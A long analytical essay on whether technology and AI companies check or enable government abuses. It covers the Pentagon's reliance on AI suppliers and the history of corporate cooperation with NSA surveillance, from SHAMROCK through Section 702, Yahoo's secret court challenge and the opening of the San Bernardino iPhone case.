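# AI companies as chokepoints for state power: a check on abuse or a channel for it

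## How a supplier can check a government or serve its abuses

Governments buy much of their computing, communications and, increasingly, artificial intelligence from private companies. American soldiers and officials use commercial language models to digest intelligence and draft plans, and public agencies in many countries run their digital services on computers rented from a few American firms. These purchases make the state dependent on its suppliers. A company may be able to stop officials from doing something unlawful if they need its product to do it. But it may also give them a reach that no ministry could have built for itself, because it serves millions of people, already holds their data and wants the government's contracts.

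### Chokepoints, checks and channels

A *chokepoint* is a supplier that a government cannot quickly replace or go around, so its refusal would stop or delay an activity. A supplier's size matters less than how quickly others could take over its work, so a small firm that runs the only working link can be a chokepoint when a giant company with three ready rivals is not. A supplier can also lose this position as the government moves work elsewhere. In September 2026, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told reporters that the department had been "solely reliant on one model", Anthropic's Claude, and that about 90% of its classified work had already moved to other suppliers, according to Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026). The department had begun to exclude Anthropic roughly half a year earlier, in a dispute over limits on use.

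An *abuse of state power* is a use of public power that breaks the law or escapes control by the courts, the legislature and the public. Whether a programme is lawful is often disputed while it runs, and the company's lawyers and the government's may each sincerely believe they are right. A supplier acts as a *check* when it stops, limits, delays or exposes an abuse. It acts as a *channel* when officials carry out an abuse through it, whether it helps willingly, under legal order, under pressure or unknowingly. The same company can do both if it refuses one request and quietly meets another.

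Most suppliers publish an *acceptable-use policy* that says what customers may not do with the product. Government buyers often want an "any lawful use" clause instead, which lets them use the product for anything the law permits, even if the supplier's policy forbids it. Under such a clause, the company has no contractual ground for objecting to a legal use that it thinks is wrong, and the government's own lawyers usually decide first what is legal.

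### What a supplier can do

A company's means of influence range from those terms to a public dispute with the government. Wei and Shu (2026), in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, list five ways a vendor can shape what an army does without having authority over it. They treat this influence as a danger to the state and propose a design to reduce it, though they ran no experiment. Their list also describes the powers a supplier has.

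Setting terms takes the least effort, but terms bind only customers who accept them, and the company still has to act when a customer breaks them. A company can also build limits into the product, for instance by training a model to refuse certain requests. These limits work without anyone watching, but they are crude. For example, a request to summarise one person's messages may be lawful only with a warrant, and the request may not show whether there is one. Wei and Shu add that the limits can change after the sale, since an updated model may handle the same request differently unless the buyer has the right to keep or return to an old version.

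To enforce its terms, a supplier has to monitor how its software is used, and whether it can depends on where the software runs. A company that hosts the model on its own machines can keep records and look for violations. On a classified network, a closed government computer system, an outside supplier normally sees nothing. An *integrator*, a contractor that builds another company's AI model into the system an agency uses, may also stand between the supplier and the agency. Wei and Shu raise the opposite concern, that an officer who has only the vendor's documentation may be unable to find out why a model refused or altered an answer in a crisis.

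A supplier is a chokepoint because it can withdraw service. Wei and Shu note that once an institution has built its routines around one family of models, the mere possibility of withdrawal changes the bargaining. After reaching its own agreement with the Pentagon in 2026, OpenAI told the public that it could terminate the contract if the government violated the terms, and that it did not expect this to happen, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Anthropic's Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility*. The effectiveness of a right to terminate depends on how likely the company is to learn about a violation and how willing it is to lose the customer.

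A company can also go to court, either to challenge an order before obeying it or to fight a penalty afterwards. Or it can tell the public what officials have asked for. Publicity may end a programme even where the company's refusal alone would only have sent officials to another supplier.

In Wei and Shu's last item, staff and procurement officers gradually adjust their expectations to what the dominant model will and will not do, so the vendor's policy comes to shape military practice without anyone having chosen it. This influence can restrain an army, but it can also accustom an army to whatever is convenient for the vendor.

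### What a state can do

The legal order is the state's most formal instrument. *Compelled assistance* is help that a statute, court order or directive requires a company to give. An order removes the company's choice, but it also creates a document that a judge can review.

Secrecy weakens that safeguard. If the law forbids a company to mention an order, its customers cannot object to the order and its rivals cannot learn from it. Contracts can be nearly as secret. In a July letter, Senator Warren's office (2026) complained that the Defense Department was expanding its use of AI while releasing "no meaningful information about contractual guardrails". Legislatures can also make companies more willing to cooperate by shielding them from suits by the people whose privacy they helped to breach, as Congress did in 2008 for the telephone companies in the warrantless wiretapping programme. Such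 immunity removes one of the main reasons for a company to refuse.

A government can use its spending to pressure a supplier without issuing an order. According to IBM's *Federal AI Spending in 2026*, the US Department of Defense accounted for 1,319 of 1,743 federal AI contracts and for 98.9% of their potential value, about $90.7 billion. A company in a dispute with the Pentagon therefore has few other federal customers of comparable size.

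*Informal pressure*, often called jawboning, is an official's request or threat made without a legal order. It is useful to officials who doubt that a court would back them. Without an order, the company has nothing obvious to challenge, and it may comply before anyone outside knows about the pressure.

A government can punish a supplier that refuses its demands. The most drastic recent form of punishment is the *supply chain risk designation*, a US finding that a supplier's product endangers national security systems, which lets agencies exclude it. When the Pentagon was threatening Anthropic with one, the legal scholar Rozenshtein (2026) pointed out in *Congress—Not the Pentagon or Anthropic—Should Set Military AI Rules* that it would end the company's government contracts and also force other Pentagon contractors to cut their ties with Anthropic, a penalty the government normally reserves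 for foreign adversaries.

Finally, the state can change supplier, or make sure it always can. Wei and Shu recommend this. In their design, the military owns the software that routes tasks, applies rules, keeps logs and records human approval, and commercial models plug into it as interchangeable parts. They suggest that buyers ask whether a mission could continue if one supplier changed its policy, withdrew its service or failed certification. If it could, that supplier is not a chokepoint. The Pentagon is moving away from reliance on one supplier. GenAI.mil, a platform intended for more than three million service members, civilian staff and contractors, opened in December 2025 with only Google's Gemini. In August 2026 it added OpenAI's ChatGPT and Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI. Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*, quoted an official who described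 the aim as an architecture that "prevents AI vendor lock".

### Seeing through a hub and cutting others off

In *Weaponised interdependence*, the political scientists Farrell and Newman (2019) study a related kind of dependence between countries, starting from the structure of networks. A network consists of nodes, such as banks or computers, and the ties between them. As it grows, newcomers tend to join the nodes that already have the most ties, and many services become more valuable with each additional user, so a few nodes become hubs through which nearly everything passes. SWIFT, the cooperative that carries payment messages between banks, grew from about 500 firms in 22 countries in 1977 to some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries by 2016. Its founders wanted to cut costs and did not intend to give anyone power over world finance.

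A state with authority over such a hub gains two powers. It can collect the information that passes through the hub, which Farrell and Newman call the *panopticon effect*, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a building in which a few people could watch everyone else. It can also limit or penalise others' use of the hub, which they call the *chokepoint effect*. For either power, the state needs laws and agencies that let it give the hub orders, not just the hub on its territory, and it may have these for one power but not the other. Farrell and Newman test this on two networks, SWIFT and the internet. The United States and its European allies could use both powers over SWIFT, so long as they agreed. With the internet, the United States could oblige companies to hand over information without its allies' consent, but it had no domestic institutions for demanding that companies cut other countries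 off.

Users know at once when a company cuts them off, and they can protest. They may never find out that a state is reading their messages, so a company that helps a state monitor its users faces less public resistance than one that disconnects them.

Farrell and Newman's chokepoint effect is a power that a state holds over outsiders, but a supplier that is a chokepoint may hold power over the state where it is headquartered. The political scientist Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, allows for this by defining weaponized interdependence as a condition in which "an actor" of any kind exploits its position in a network to gain a bargaining advantage. The two kinds of power can also combine, as when a government's pressure on a company affects the company's foreign customers. A House of Commons committee raised this concern in July 2026, citing American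 limits on access to the newest Anthropic and OpenAI models as evidence that Britain may not be able to count on its allies for such technology, according to eWeek's *UK AI Sovereignty Warning Exposes Risk of US Model Dependence*.

### Companies between the state and its targets

Legal scholars long expected a few large technology companies to make domestic surveillance easier. *Surveillance Intermediaries* (Rozenshtein, 2018) summarizes their argument that a government can control a handful of firms more easily than many users and small providers. The firms would have their own reasons to help: to obey the law, to feel that they were fighting terrorism, to please regulators, or to sell data and services to the police. Informal arrangements between officials and executives would let the government get around legal limits, and secrecy would make compliance routine.

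Rozenshtein thinks this picture is incomplete. He opens with Apple's refusal in 2016 to help the FBI unlock a dead terrorist's iPhone, in defiance of a court order. Companies like Apple, Google, Facebook and Microsoft are *surveillance intermediaries*, which stand between the government and people's data and have commercial and ideological reasons to resist. Rozenshtein describes three techniques they use. Under "proceduralism and litigiousness", companies stop cooperating voluntarily, do the minimum that the law requires and fight many demands in court. "Technological unilateralism" means designing products to make surveillance harder, such as a phone that its maker cannot unlock. "Policy mobilization" means rallying legislators and voters against a programme.

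In this account, much of a company's value as a check comes from prompting other parts of government to act as checks too, so its resistance has consequences beyond the single request. When a company litigates, a judge sees a practice that officials might have preferred to keep to themselves, and when it lobbies, Congress has to take a position. Resistance also draws in parts of the executive with other priorities, such as the agencies responsible for trade and foreign relations.

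Rozenshtein also sees a drawback in products that nobody can search. Litigation and lobbying leave the decision with courts and voters, but such products take it away from them. *Surveillance Intermediaries* concludes that this technological unilateralism undermines democratic control when it prevents the government from exercising lawful authority. A company that blocks a properly supervised search of a murderer's phone, for example, has not stopped an abuse.

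The theory fits companies that sell to the public. Apple could expect many iPhone owners to approve of its stand. But when an AI company sells to an army, resisting the army displeases a paying customer. Other customers and employees may still admire the refusal, and that can be worth money, but the commercial incentive that Rozenshtein relies on is weaker and may favor compliance instead.

### How the number of suppliers matters

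Competition among suppliers, which normally protects customers, also makes it easier for officials to find a supplier that will help with an abuse. Suppose, for illustration, that each supplier refuses with probability 0.5, independently of the others. With a single supplier, the officials fail to get help half the time. With four suppliers, any one of which is enough, they fail only if all four refuse, which has a probability of 0.5⁴, or 1 in 16.

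In practice, suppliers' refusals are not independent. Suppose the first supplier refuses, the state punishes it, and each of the other three, having seen this, refuses with probability 0.1. The state then fails to find a supplier 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 of the time, or 1 time in 2,000. A bipartisan group of former US officials feared a similar effect in October 2026, when it asked a federal appeals court to reconsider its decision in the Anthropic case. Vincent reported for the news site DefenseScoop that month that the group warned the ruling would "threaten all defense contractors". Dependence can also make it harder for the state to find a supplier. If all four companies followed a common rule and always made the same decision, the state would again fail 1 time in 2.

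An AI system usually needs a company to host it as well as a company to make it. A government that can run models on only one firm's computers therefore gains little from having four competing model makers. If the host and each model maker independently refuse half the time, the government succeeds in 15/16 × 1/2 = 15/32 of cases and fails in 17/32, slightly more often than if a single company supplied everything.

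| Illustrative situation | Chance that the state cannot get help |
|---|---|
| One supplier | 1 in 2 |
| Four suppliers, independent refusals | 1 in 16 |
| Four suppliers, three of them frightened by the punishment of the first | 1 in 2,000 |
| Four suppliers that always decide alike | 1 in 2 |
| Four independent model makers that all need one host | 17 in 32 |

A single supplier looks like the best guard against abuse in these numbers only because they hold its willingness to refuse constant. A government that depends on one company has a strong reason to pressure it, and can direct all its orders, favours and threats at it. If the pressure cuts the probability of refusal from 0.5 to 0.1, the state fails 1 time in 10, and when it succeeds it gets the whole capability and all the data the company holds. A single supplier also leaves fewer witnesses, because each company that refuses is an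 outsider who knows what the state wanted. If officials approach four independent suppliers in turn until one agrees, and each refuses with probability 0.5, they get an average of 15/16 of a refusal, compared with half a refusal from one supplier.

### How few suppliers governments have

Few companies supply AI for the most sensitive American uses. On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements to deploy technology from seven companies on its classified networks: SpaceX (which now includes xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. Oracle joined within hours, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026). Amazon and Oracle mainly provide hosting and Nvidia mainly makes chips, so the government has fewer than eight possible suppliers of a leading model.

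Outside defence, the best comparison between countries covers cloud computing, the renting of computers over the internet. In *Technology dependence from scale economies* (2026), Lehdonvirta, Kilpi and Kässi examined 23,876 public-sector digital services in 158 countries and estimated the share that ran on American providers. It was 81% in Bahrain, 76% in Singapore, 51% in the United Kingdom, 49% in Japan, 26% in Italy, 1% in South Korea and zero in China.

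Lehdonvirta and his colleagues found that Farrell and Newman's network theory did not explain the differences, and they propose a simpler explanation. Small countries cannot afford the research and development needed to sustain a domestic rival to the dominant supplier, and high wages in rich countries keep officials from falling back on labor-intensive, low-tech methods. Small rich countries are therefore the most dependent, while large rich ones can choose between building an industry and accepting dependence. On this view, a chokepoint arises more from the lack of a substitute than from anyone's position in a network, and governments could loosen it by pooling their demand. The figures combine all American providers, so they measure exposure to one country's companies and its government's orders, but not how often a service depends on one firm.

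AI supply is more concentrated in Britain. Microsoft has won over £1 billion in contracts since 2018, nearly three times as much as the next supplier, the data-analysis company Palantir, and far more than the rest of the market combined, according to *Fault Lines* (Lyu, Taghiyeva and colleagues, 2026). One interviewee described local councils as "at the mercy of vendors to an extent". The complaint was about slow responses to requests for new features, but a council that cannot get a feature added is also unlikely to get a harmful one removed.

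### Five questions for each case

Disputes between governments and their suppliers differ in technology, country and motive. Five questions make them comparable.

1. What did the state want? The answer includes the legal basis that officials gave, if they gave one, and whether anyone outside the executive had approved it.
2. What could the company do? A supplier that cannot see how a customer uses its product, or that a rival could replace in a week, has fewer choices than its public statements may suggest.
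3. What did the company do? It may have refused, complied, complied while suing, or altered its product, and its private conduct may differ from its announcements.
4. How did the state answer? Officials may have gone to court, threatened, punished, legislated, bought elsewhere or let the matter drop.
5. Did the contested activity stop? A company can end its own part in a programme while the programme carries on with another supplier.

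## The telephone companies and warrantless wiretapping

The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications for the United States, has always depended on private carriers. Telegraph and telephone companies own the cables and switches that carry messages into and out of the country, and the agency could not easily build its own. The carriers began helping in 1945 under an unwritten arrangement with the Army. After the attacks of September 2001, they helped in response to written requests. They now do so under legal orders, which also apply to internet and cloud companies.

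### Project SHAMROCK

During the Second World War, censorship law gave military intelligence access to international telegrams. The Army wanted to keep reading foreign governments' messages in peacetime, so in August 1945 it sent two representatives to New York to ask ITT, Western Union and RCA for copies. The Senate's Church Committee, led by Frank Church, reconstructed these meetings thirty years later in *National Security Agency Surveillance Affecting Americans*.

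An ITT official refused outright. A Western Union vice president agreed to take part unless the Attorney General ruled the interception illegal. The Army's representatives then went back to ITT and suggested that it would not want to be the only company to refuse, and ITT's president agreed on a similar condition. The companies' lawyers all advised against taking part, but the executives were willing to ignore this advice if the Attorney General would protect the companies from the consequences.

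The companies received verbal assurances but no change in the law. In December 1947 Defense Secretary James Forrestal, speaking for President Truman, told ITT and RCA that they would not face prosecution, but warned that he could not bind his successors. In June 1948 his office tried to get Congress to amend the law. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the change, but not unanimously. Forrestal's representative did not want a debate on the Senate floor, so the bill died. Forrestal's successor repeated the assurances in 1949. The Church Committee found no evidence that the companies ever asked for them again.

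The NSA inherited the arrangement in 1952 and gradually expanded it. RCA and ITT handed over almost all their international traffic, while Western Union supplied mainly the messages of foreign targets. Once carriers began storing messages on magnetic tape in the 1960s, the agency could search them by computer for names on a watch list, which from 1967 included Americans active in the antiwar and civil rights movements. In the last years of the programme, its analysts reviewed about 150,000 telegrams a month. The company managers who ran the arrangement believed the agency took only foreign traffic, and they never asked whether it was reading their American customers' telegrams. When Western Union officials found the agency's microfilm machine on their premises in 1968 and asked about it, the courier said he did not know the basis for the arrangement.

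Defense Secretary James Schlesinger ended SHAMROCK in May 1975. The NSA said the programme had lost its value and the risk of exposure had grown. The Church Committee concluded that taking Americans' telegrams without a warrant appeared to violate the Fourth Amendment, which bars unreasonable searches.

The committee's work led Congress to pass the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) in 1978, as Democracy Now! noted in an interview with the committee's former chief counsel. FISA created a secret court, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, to approve national security wiretaps inside the United States. Federal wiretap law also came to require that, before helping with a wiretap, a telephone company receive either a court order or a written certificate from the Attorney General or another specified official stating that no court order is required.

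### What the NSA asked for after September 2001

On 4 October 2001 President George W. Bush authorised the NSA to bypass that court. The best account of the companies' part is the NSA Office of the Inspector General's *ST-09-0002 Working Draft* (2009), a classified review that the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden leaked and the Guardian published in 2013. It is unfinished, is written from the agency's perspective, and identifies the companies only by letters.

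The President's order covered the content of calls and emails if there was probable cause to believe that one party was in Afghanistan or involved in international terrorism. It also covered metadata, the records of who contacted whom and when, if at least one party was abroad or no party was a known US citizen. The order ran for 30 days, and the President kept renewing it.

Few people saw the legal reasoning. The Vice President's counsel, David Addington, drafted the order, and the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel wrote an opinion supporting it. Addington twice refused to let NSA officials read the opinion when they asked. The order's legality was open to doubt because in 1999 the Justice Department had told the agency that FISA did not permit a similar plan to analyse the call records of presumed Americans.

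The agency needed the companies because most international calls pass through a small number of switches, which the Inspector General called "chokepoints". Three companies could give it access to about 81% of calls into and out of the country (39% through Company A, 28% through Company B and 14% through Company C). The NSA's director, Michael Hayden, first wrote to the three on 16 October 2001. He asked for the collection of international traffic, some of it ending in the United States, along with aggregated call records and data showing which computers had communicated. He wrote that the President had authorised this help with the Attorney General's legal concurrence. The agency had sent 147 such letters by December 2006. Its staff told the companies that taking part was voluntary.

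| Company | Letters | Response |
|---|---|---|
| A | 44 | Supplied call and email content, call records and internet metadata |
| B | 44 | Supplied the same four kinds of data |
| C | 46 | Supplied call content from 2001, and email content and internet metadata from 2005 |
| D, an internet provider | 11 | Supplied a little email content for some months in 2003 |
| E | 2 | Chief executive agreed in 2002; general counsel later declined |
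| F, an internet provider | 0 | Chief executive reportedly agreed, but the company stayed out over liability |
| G | 0 | Wanted advice from outside lawyers, so the NSA dropped the approach |

Companies A and B offered to help the NSA before the President signed the order. Company B offered call records, but the NSA had no authority to accept them and referred the company to the FBI.

The companies that wanted more legal cover got different results. In June 2003, Company C asked for a written opinion from the Attorney General and an instruction to comply. In August he sent the company a letter that said the programme was legal and directed it to help. When Company G wanted to consult outside lawyers, the agency ended the talks because it judged the risk of disclosure greater than the value of the company's data.

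The White House counsel signed the March 2004 renewal in place of the Attorney General, after the Office of Legal Counsel had concluded that collecting internet metadata in bulk was illegal. The NSA's next letters to the companies reflected the change, a sign that something was wrong, but Companies A, B and C continued to supply call content until January 2007. Government lawyers forced a pause of almost four months in the bulk collection of internet metadata. The President withdrew the authority for it eight days after the renewal, and in July the FISA court approved an order that restored most of it.

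### Room 641A

Mark Klein, a technician at AT&T for more than 22 years, provided the most detailed public evidence of how a company's network could supply data to the agency. In 2006 he gave a sworn declaration and internal AT&T wiring documents to the lawyers in a lawsuit against the company. He described equipment at an AT&T building on Folsom Street in San Francisco, where the company's internet network exchanged traffic with other networks over fibre-optic cables.

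Engineers had routed these cables through a cabinet of optical splitters. A splitter divides the light in a fibre into two beams that each carry all the data. One beam continued to its normal destination, so customers noticed nothing. The other went to Room 641A, which was locked to ordinary technicians. AT&T's equipment list for the room included a Narus traffic analyser, a machine that can search large flows of data for whatever matches a set of rules.

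Klein had connected circuits to the splitters himself. He had also learned that an NSA agent had interviewed a colleague for a special job, and that the colleague then worked in the room. Other technicians told him about similar splitters in Seattle, San Jose, Los Angeles and San Diego.

His evidence of the copying is strong, but he could not show which messages the machines selected or what the NSA kept. J. Scott Marcus, a former adviser to the Federal Communications Commission who testified for the plaintiffs, thought the designers had not tried to exclude mainly domestic traffic. But the Inspector General wrote that, for internet metadata, the agency chose links that carried mostly foreign traffic. The two accounts may describe different equipment, since the Inspector General's draft does not mention the room.

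The Inspector General reported that, for telephone calls, the NSA sent its targets to the companies, which set up the collection themselves. For internet content, NSA staff sent instructions directly to equipment on company premises. A company could still unplug that equipment, but it had no occasion to object to a particular target.

### Qwest's refusal

Denver-based Qwest is the usual example of a carrier that refused. After a USA Today report in May 2006, CBS News quoted a statement by the lawyer for Joseph Nacchio, Qwest's chief executive until June 2002. According to the statement, Nacchio learned that the government had no court authority for its request and did not want to seek any. He concluded, the statement said, that handing over call records would break the privacy rules of the Telecommunications Act.

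Nacchio later said that the NSA had made its proposal at a meeting on 27 February 2001, more than six months before the attacks, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pre-9/11 wiretap bid is alleged*. If true, this would undermine the government's explanation that the emergency made the programme necessary.

He had strong reasons to tell the story this way. Prosecutors had charged him with insider trading for selling Qwest shares while knowing that the company's prospects were worsening, and a jury convicted him in April 2007. He argued in his defence that he had expected lucrative secret government contracts, and he suggested that the NSA had withheld them because of his refusal. The trial judge ruled the matter irrelevant to the charges, so no court tested it.

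The Inspector General's entry on Company E supports part of the account. The Salt Lake Tribune (2019) identified Company E as Qwest, and *Olympic Fact-Checking of the NSA*, on the national security blog emptywheel, presumed the same. The NSA asked the company for call records to help protect the 2002 Winter Olympics in Salt Lake City. On 11 February 2002 its chief executive agreed to cooperate, and eight days later the company proposed ways to copy the records. Talks continued into 2003, by which time Nacchio had left Qwest, and the general counsel eventually decided against helping.

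KSL's *NSA was spying on Salt Lake City during Olympics* relayed a Wall Street Journal report that Qwest had worked with the FBI and the NSA to collect texts and emails in the Salt Lake City area for six months. Nacchio has said he knew nothing of any cooperation during the Olympics and that officials could have dealt with other executives without his knowledge, according to PressFrom (2019).

If Company E is Qwest, then Qwest declined the lasting role that others accepted, but its general counsel probably deserves at least as much credit as Nacchio. The refusal had little effect on the programme, because the NSA already had access to 81% of international calls through the other three companies. The agency sent Company E two letters and did not pursue it further.

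### *Hepting v. AT&T* and the 2008 immunity

The New York Times revealed the programme in December 2005. The next month the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued AT&T on behalf of Tash Hepting and other customers, and Klein's documents became the main evidence in the case. Under the Wiretap Act a court can award each victim $10,000 or more, so a class of only one million customers could have claimed $10 billion.

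The government intervened and asked the court to dismiss the case to protect state secrets. Judge Vaughn Walker refused in July 2006. He found that officials and AT&T had already disclosed too much for the subject to be secret, and that no reasonable company could have thought the alleged dragnet was legal. AT&T and the government appealed, and other customers filed dozens of similar suits against AT&T, Verizon and other carriers.

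The companies had a serious defence. The requests came weeks after an attack that killed nearly 3,000 people, from an agency that had worked with American companies for decades. The letters cited the President's authority and the Attorney General's agreement, and executives could not see the classified opinion behind them. Supporters of immunity argued that a company should not have to review the President's powers itself in an emergency, and that if the courts punished firms for trusting such letters, companies might delay the next urgent request. After reviewing the letters, the Senate Intelligence Committee concluded in 2007 that the companies had acted in good faith. Even the critical legal review of 2004 had found three of the four kinds of collection supportable.

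Parts of the record weaken this defence. According to the Inspector General, Companies A and B first supplied call content on 6 October 2001, ten days before the first letter, so they seem to have begun on the promise of written assurance. The early letters came from the NSA's director, though wiretap law called for a certificate from the Attorney General or another specified official. The Inspector General recorded certificates under that provision only on 24 January 2006, after the programme had become public. An emergency can excuse haste in October 2001 more easily than in 2005, and Companies E and F had stayed out because of the risk their lawyers saw.

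The FBI also relied on informal assurances. The Justice Department's inspector general found in *Review of the FBI Use of Exigent Letters* (2010) that, starting in 2003, an FBI unit obtained telephone records from three providers with "exigent letters" that did not meet legal requirements. The unit's chief, who had not asked the FBI's lawyers, said he approved the letters partly because an analyst at one of the companies had told him that "the lawyers" had cleared them.

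Congress gave the companies immunity from these suits in the FISA Amendments Act of July 2008. A court had to dismiss a suit if the Attorney General certified either that the company had given no help or that it had acted on a written request stating that the President had authorised the activity and that it was lawful. The court could keep secret which ground applied, so a dismissal did not have to reveal whether the company had taken part. Judge Walker dismissed the cases in June 2009, an appeals court upheld the immunity in 2011, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the customers' appeal in 2012. A parallel suit against the government, *Jewel v. NSA*, ended in 2022 without a ruling on whether the surveillance had been legal.

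The law spared the companies that had cooperated possible billions in liability, leaving them with several years of legal fees and bad publicity. It gave nothing to those that had refused. A company that later received a similar request could reasonably expect Congress to rescue it if it had a letter from the government. But six years of litigation made informal help look dangerous. After the story broke, one provider told the NSA that it no longer wanted to supply call records unless a court compelled it to, an instance of what Rozenshtein calls proceduralism. The FISA court issued such an order in May 2006. Collection continued without a break, though fewer people could see the data and the Justice Department supervised its use more closely.

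### From requests to directives

By January 2007 the government had moved the rest of the programme under court orders, and this change had a larger effect on the collection of content. Under the new order the number of foreign phone numbers and email addresses under surveillance fell from 11,000 to 3,000. The Inspector General reported that the NSA found the paperwork unsustainable. Congress responded with a temporary law in 2007 and then with Section 702, part of the same 2008 Act that gave the companies immunity.

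Under Section 702, the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence certify each year what kinds of foreign intelligence they want and how they will choose targets. The FISA court reviews the certifications and procedures but does not approve individual targets, who must be foreigners believed to be outside the country. The government then sends directives to communications companies, which must hand over the targets' messages. The government covers a company's costs, and the law gives the company immunity for complying. A company can challenge a directive in the FISA court, as Yahoo did without success under the 2007 law. If a company refuses to comply, the government can ask the court to force it, and the court typically has up to 30 days to rule, according to Defense One (2026).

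Compelled assistance thus replaced voluntary assistance. A company no longer has to judge whether the President's lawyers are right, but it can no longer simply refuse, as Company E did. The scale has grown, and the government estimated that it had 349,823 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). The surveillance also captures Americans' side of conversations with those targets. The FBI can search the collected communications for an American's messages without a warrant, which critics regard as a way around the Fourth Amendment. The FBI reported that such searches fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025.

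In April 2024 Congress widened the class of companies that the government can direct to help with surveillance. The FISA court and its court of review had ruled that one company, whose name remained secret, was not a "provider" under the law. The new law extended the term to any service provider with access to equipment that is or may be used to transmit or store communications, but excluded homes, hotels, restaurants and community facilities. Opponents such as Senator Ron Wyden feared that the government could now enlist landlords and maintenance contractors. The Justice Department promised to apply the new definition only to the type of company in the court case.

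The wider wording matters even if the department keeps its promise. A cloud company that resists may rent space for its computers from a data-centre owner with fewer legal staff and no relationship with the affected customers, and officials could turn to that owner instead.

The same law extended Section 702 only until April 2026, and a tied House vote defeated a warrant requirement for searching Americans' messages. After short extensions, Congress failed to agree on a renewal and the provision expired on 12 June 2026. Surveillance continued because existing orders and directives last until their own expiry dates, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains. The law firm Wiley also told providers that a directive could outlast the statute, in *Congress Again Approaches Deadline for Extending FISA 702 Authorities* (2026). The FISA court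 had approved the latest certifications on 17 March 2026, according to the Brennan Center for Justice (2026), so the companies could remain under orders until March 2027. Before the lapse, Malay Mail (2026) reported that telecommunications companies might hesitate without a clear renewal.

By late November the debate had moved to the outgoing Congress. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) reports that the administration and some senior Democrats wanted a renewal before the new Democratic majorities took their seats, and that one Republican senator proposed attaching it to the annual defence bill. Representative Jim Himes, the leading Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, expected "a very different 702" if the matter waited. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Wyden and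 others opposed a quick renewal without major reforms and had long sought a warrant requirement. As of 18 November, negotiators had not settled whether the defence bill would include the renewal. The government bases its case on the value of the intelligence, which it says contributes to more than 60% of the President's daily briefing (Michigan Public, 2026).

### The five questions

| Question | SHAMROCK | Programme of 2001–2007 | Section 702 |
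|---|---|---|---|
| What did the state want? | International telegrams, on verbal assurances | Calls, emails and metadata, on the President's authority | Foreign targets' messages, under yearly court approval |
| What could the company do? | Refuse, since it controlled the traffic | Refuse, since help was voluntary | Challenge a directive in court |
| What did it do? | All three carriers took part | Three carriers took a full part; others helped little or declined | Companies must comply; Yahoo fought an order under the 2007 law |
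| How did the state answer? | Promised protection from prosecution | Sent more letters, then granted immunity | Can ask the court to compel a company |
| Did the activity stop? | Yes, in 1975 | It continued under court orders | No, despite the lapse in June 2026 |

The collection of Americans' call records gives the clearest answer to the fifth question. The provider that insisted on a court order in 2006 brought the collection under judicial oversight, but judges renewed the order in secret every few months. The public learned of it in June 2013, when Snowden leaked one of the orders. A federal appeals court ruled in May 2015 that the law had never authorised the collection. Congress ended bulk collection the following month, after the telephone companies had been supplying the records for more than thirteen years.

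## Yahoo, Apple and AI chat records: demands for customers' data

The telephone carriers handled messages in transit. Internet companies also store them, often for years, and people now type things into chatbots that they might not put in an email. A government that wants this material usually asks the company for it. The company's options depend partly on its lawyers and partly on whether it can read the data.

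### Yahoo's secret challenge

In 2007 the US government served Yahoo with directives under the Protect America Act, the temporary law that preceded Section 702. They required Yahoo to help collect the communications of people whom officials reasonably believed to be abroad, without a separate warrant for each person. Yahoo refused, and the government asked the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court to force it to comply. The court ruled on that motion in 2008 in *In re Directives to Yahoo!, Inc* (2014), which officials kept secret for six years. Yahoo's customers could not know that the company was in court over their messages.

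Yahoo argued that the directives violated its customers' Fourth Amendment rights. On 25 April 2008 the court held that the directives were lawful and ordered Yahoo to comply, according to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. Yahoo appealed and asked the court to suspend the order in the meantime. The court refused, so Yahoo began to comply under threat of contempt, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *In re Directives to Yahoo*.

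Yahoo could not have afforded to keep refusing. Its general counsel, Ron Bell, later said that the government had threatened fines of $250,000 a day, PBS reported. The government also proposed doubling the daily fine every week. The appeal took seventeen weeks, and on those terms even ten weeks of refusal would have cost about $1.8 billion.

On 22 August 2008 the appeal court accepted that Yahoo could raise its customers' rights, which mattered because customers who do not know about surveillance cannot challenge it. But it found that foreign intelligence collection of this kind did not need a warrant and that the government's safeguards were adequate. In a passage quoted in The New American's *NSA to Yahoo*, the judges wrote that Yahoo had presented "no evidence of any actual harm". Yahoo was badly placed to find such evidence, since it could see what it handed over but not what analysts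 did with it. In 2011, after learning of the problem from the government, the lower court found that another part of the NSA's collection, which took messages directly from internet cables, had violated the Fourth Amendment.

An unclassified version of the appeal ruling appeared in January 2009 without Yahoo's name. For more than four years, other companies could read that a provider had fought and lost, but the public could not credit Yahoo. The government released briefs and further parts of the ruling on 11 September 2014, according to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Release of Oral Argument Transcript from the Protect America Act Litigation*. A leaked NSA slide dated the start of collection from Google and Facebook to 2009 and from Apple to 2012. Yahoo's defeat may have discouraged these companies from suing, though they had other reasons to comply. Yahoo's resistance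 delayed the collection of its customers' messages by some months and left the government with a binding precedent.

### The San Bernardino iPhone

In December 2015 Syed Rizwan Farook and his wife killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California, and died in a gunfight with police. The FBI recovered an iPhone 5c that the county, Farook's employer, had issued to him. Agents had a warrant and the county's consent, but not the passcode. Apple had already given them older backups from iCloud. The phone might have made a new backup, but the county had reset the iCloud password at the FBI's request, which prevented it.

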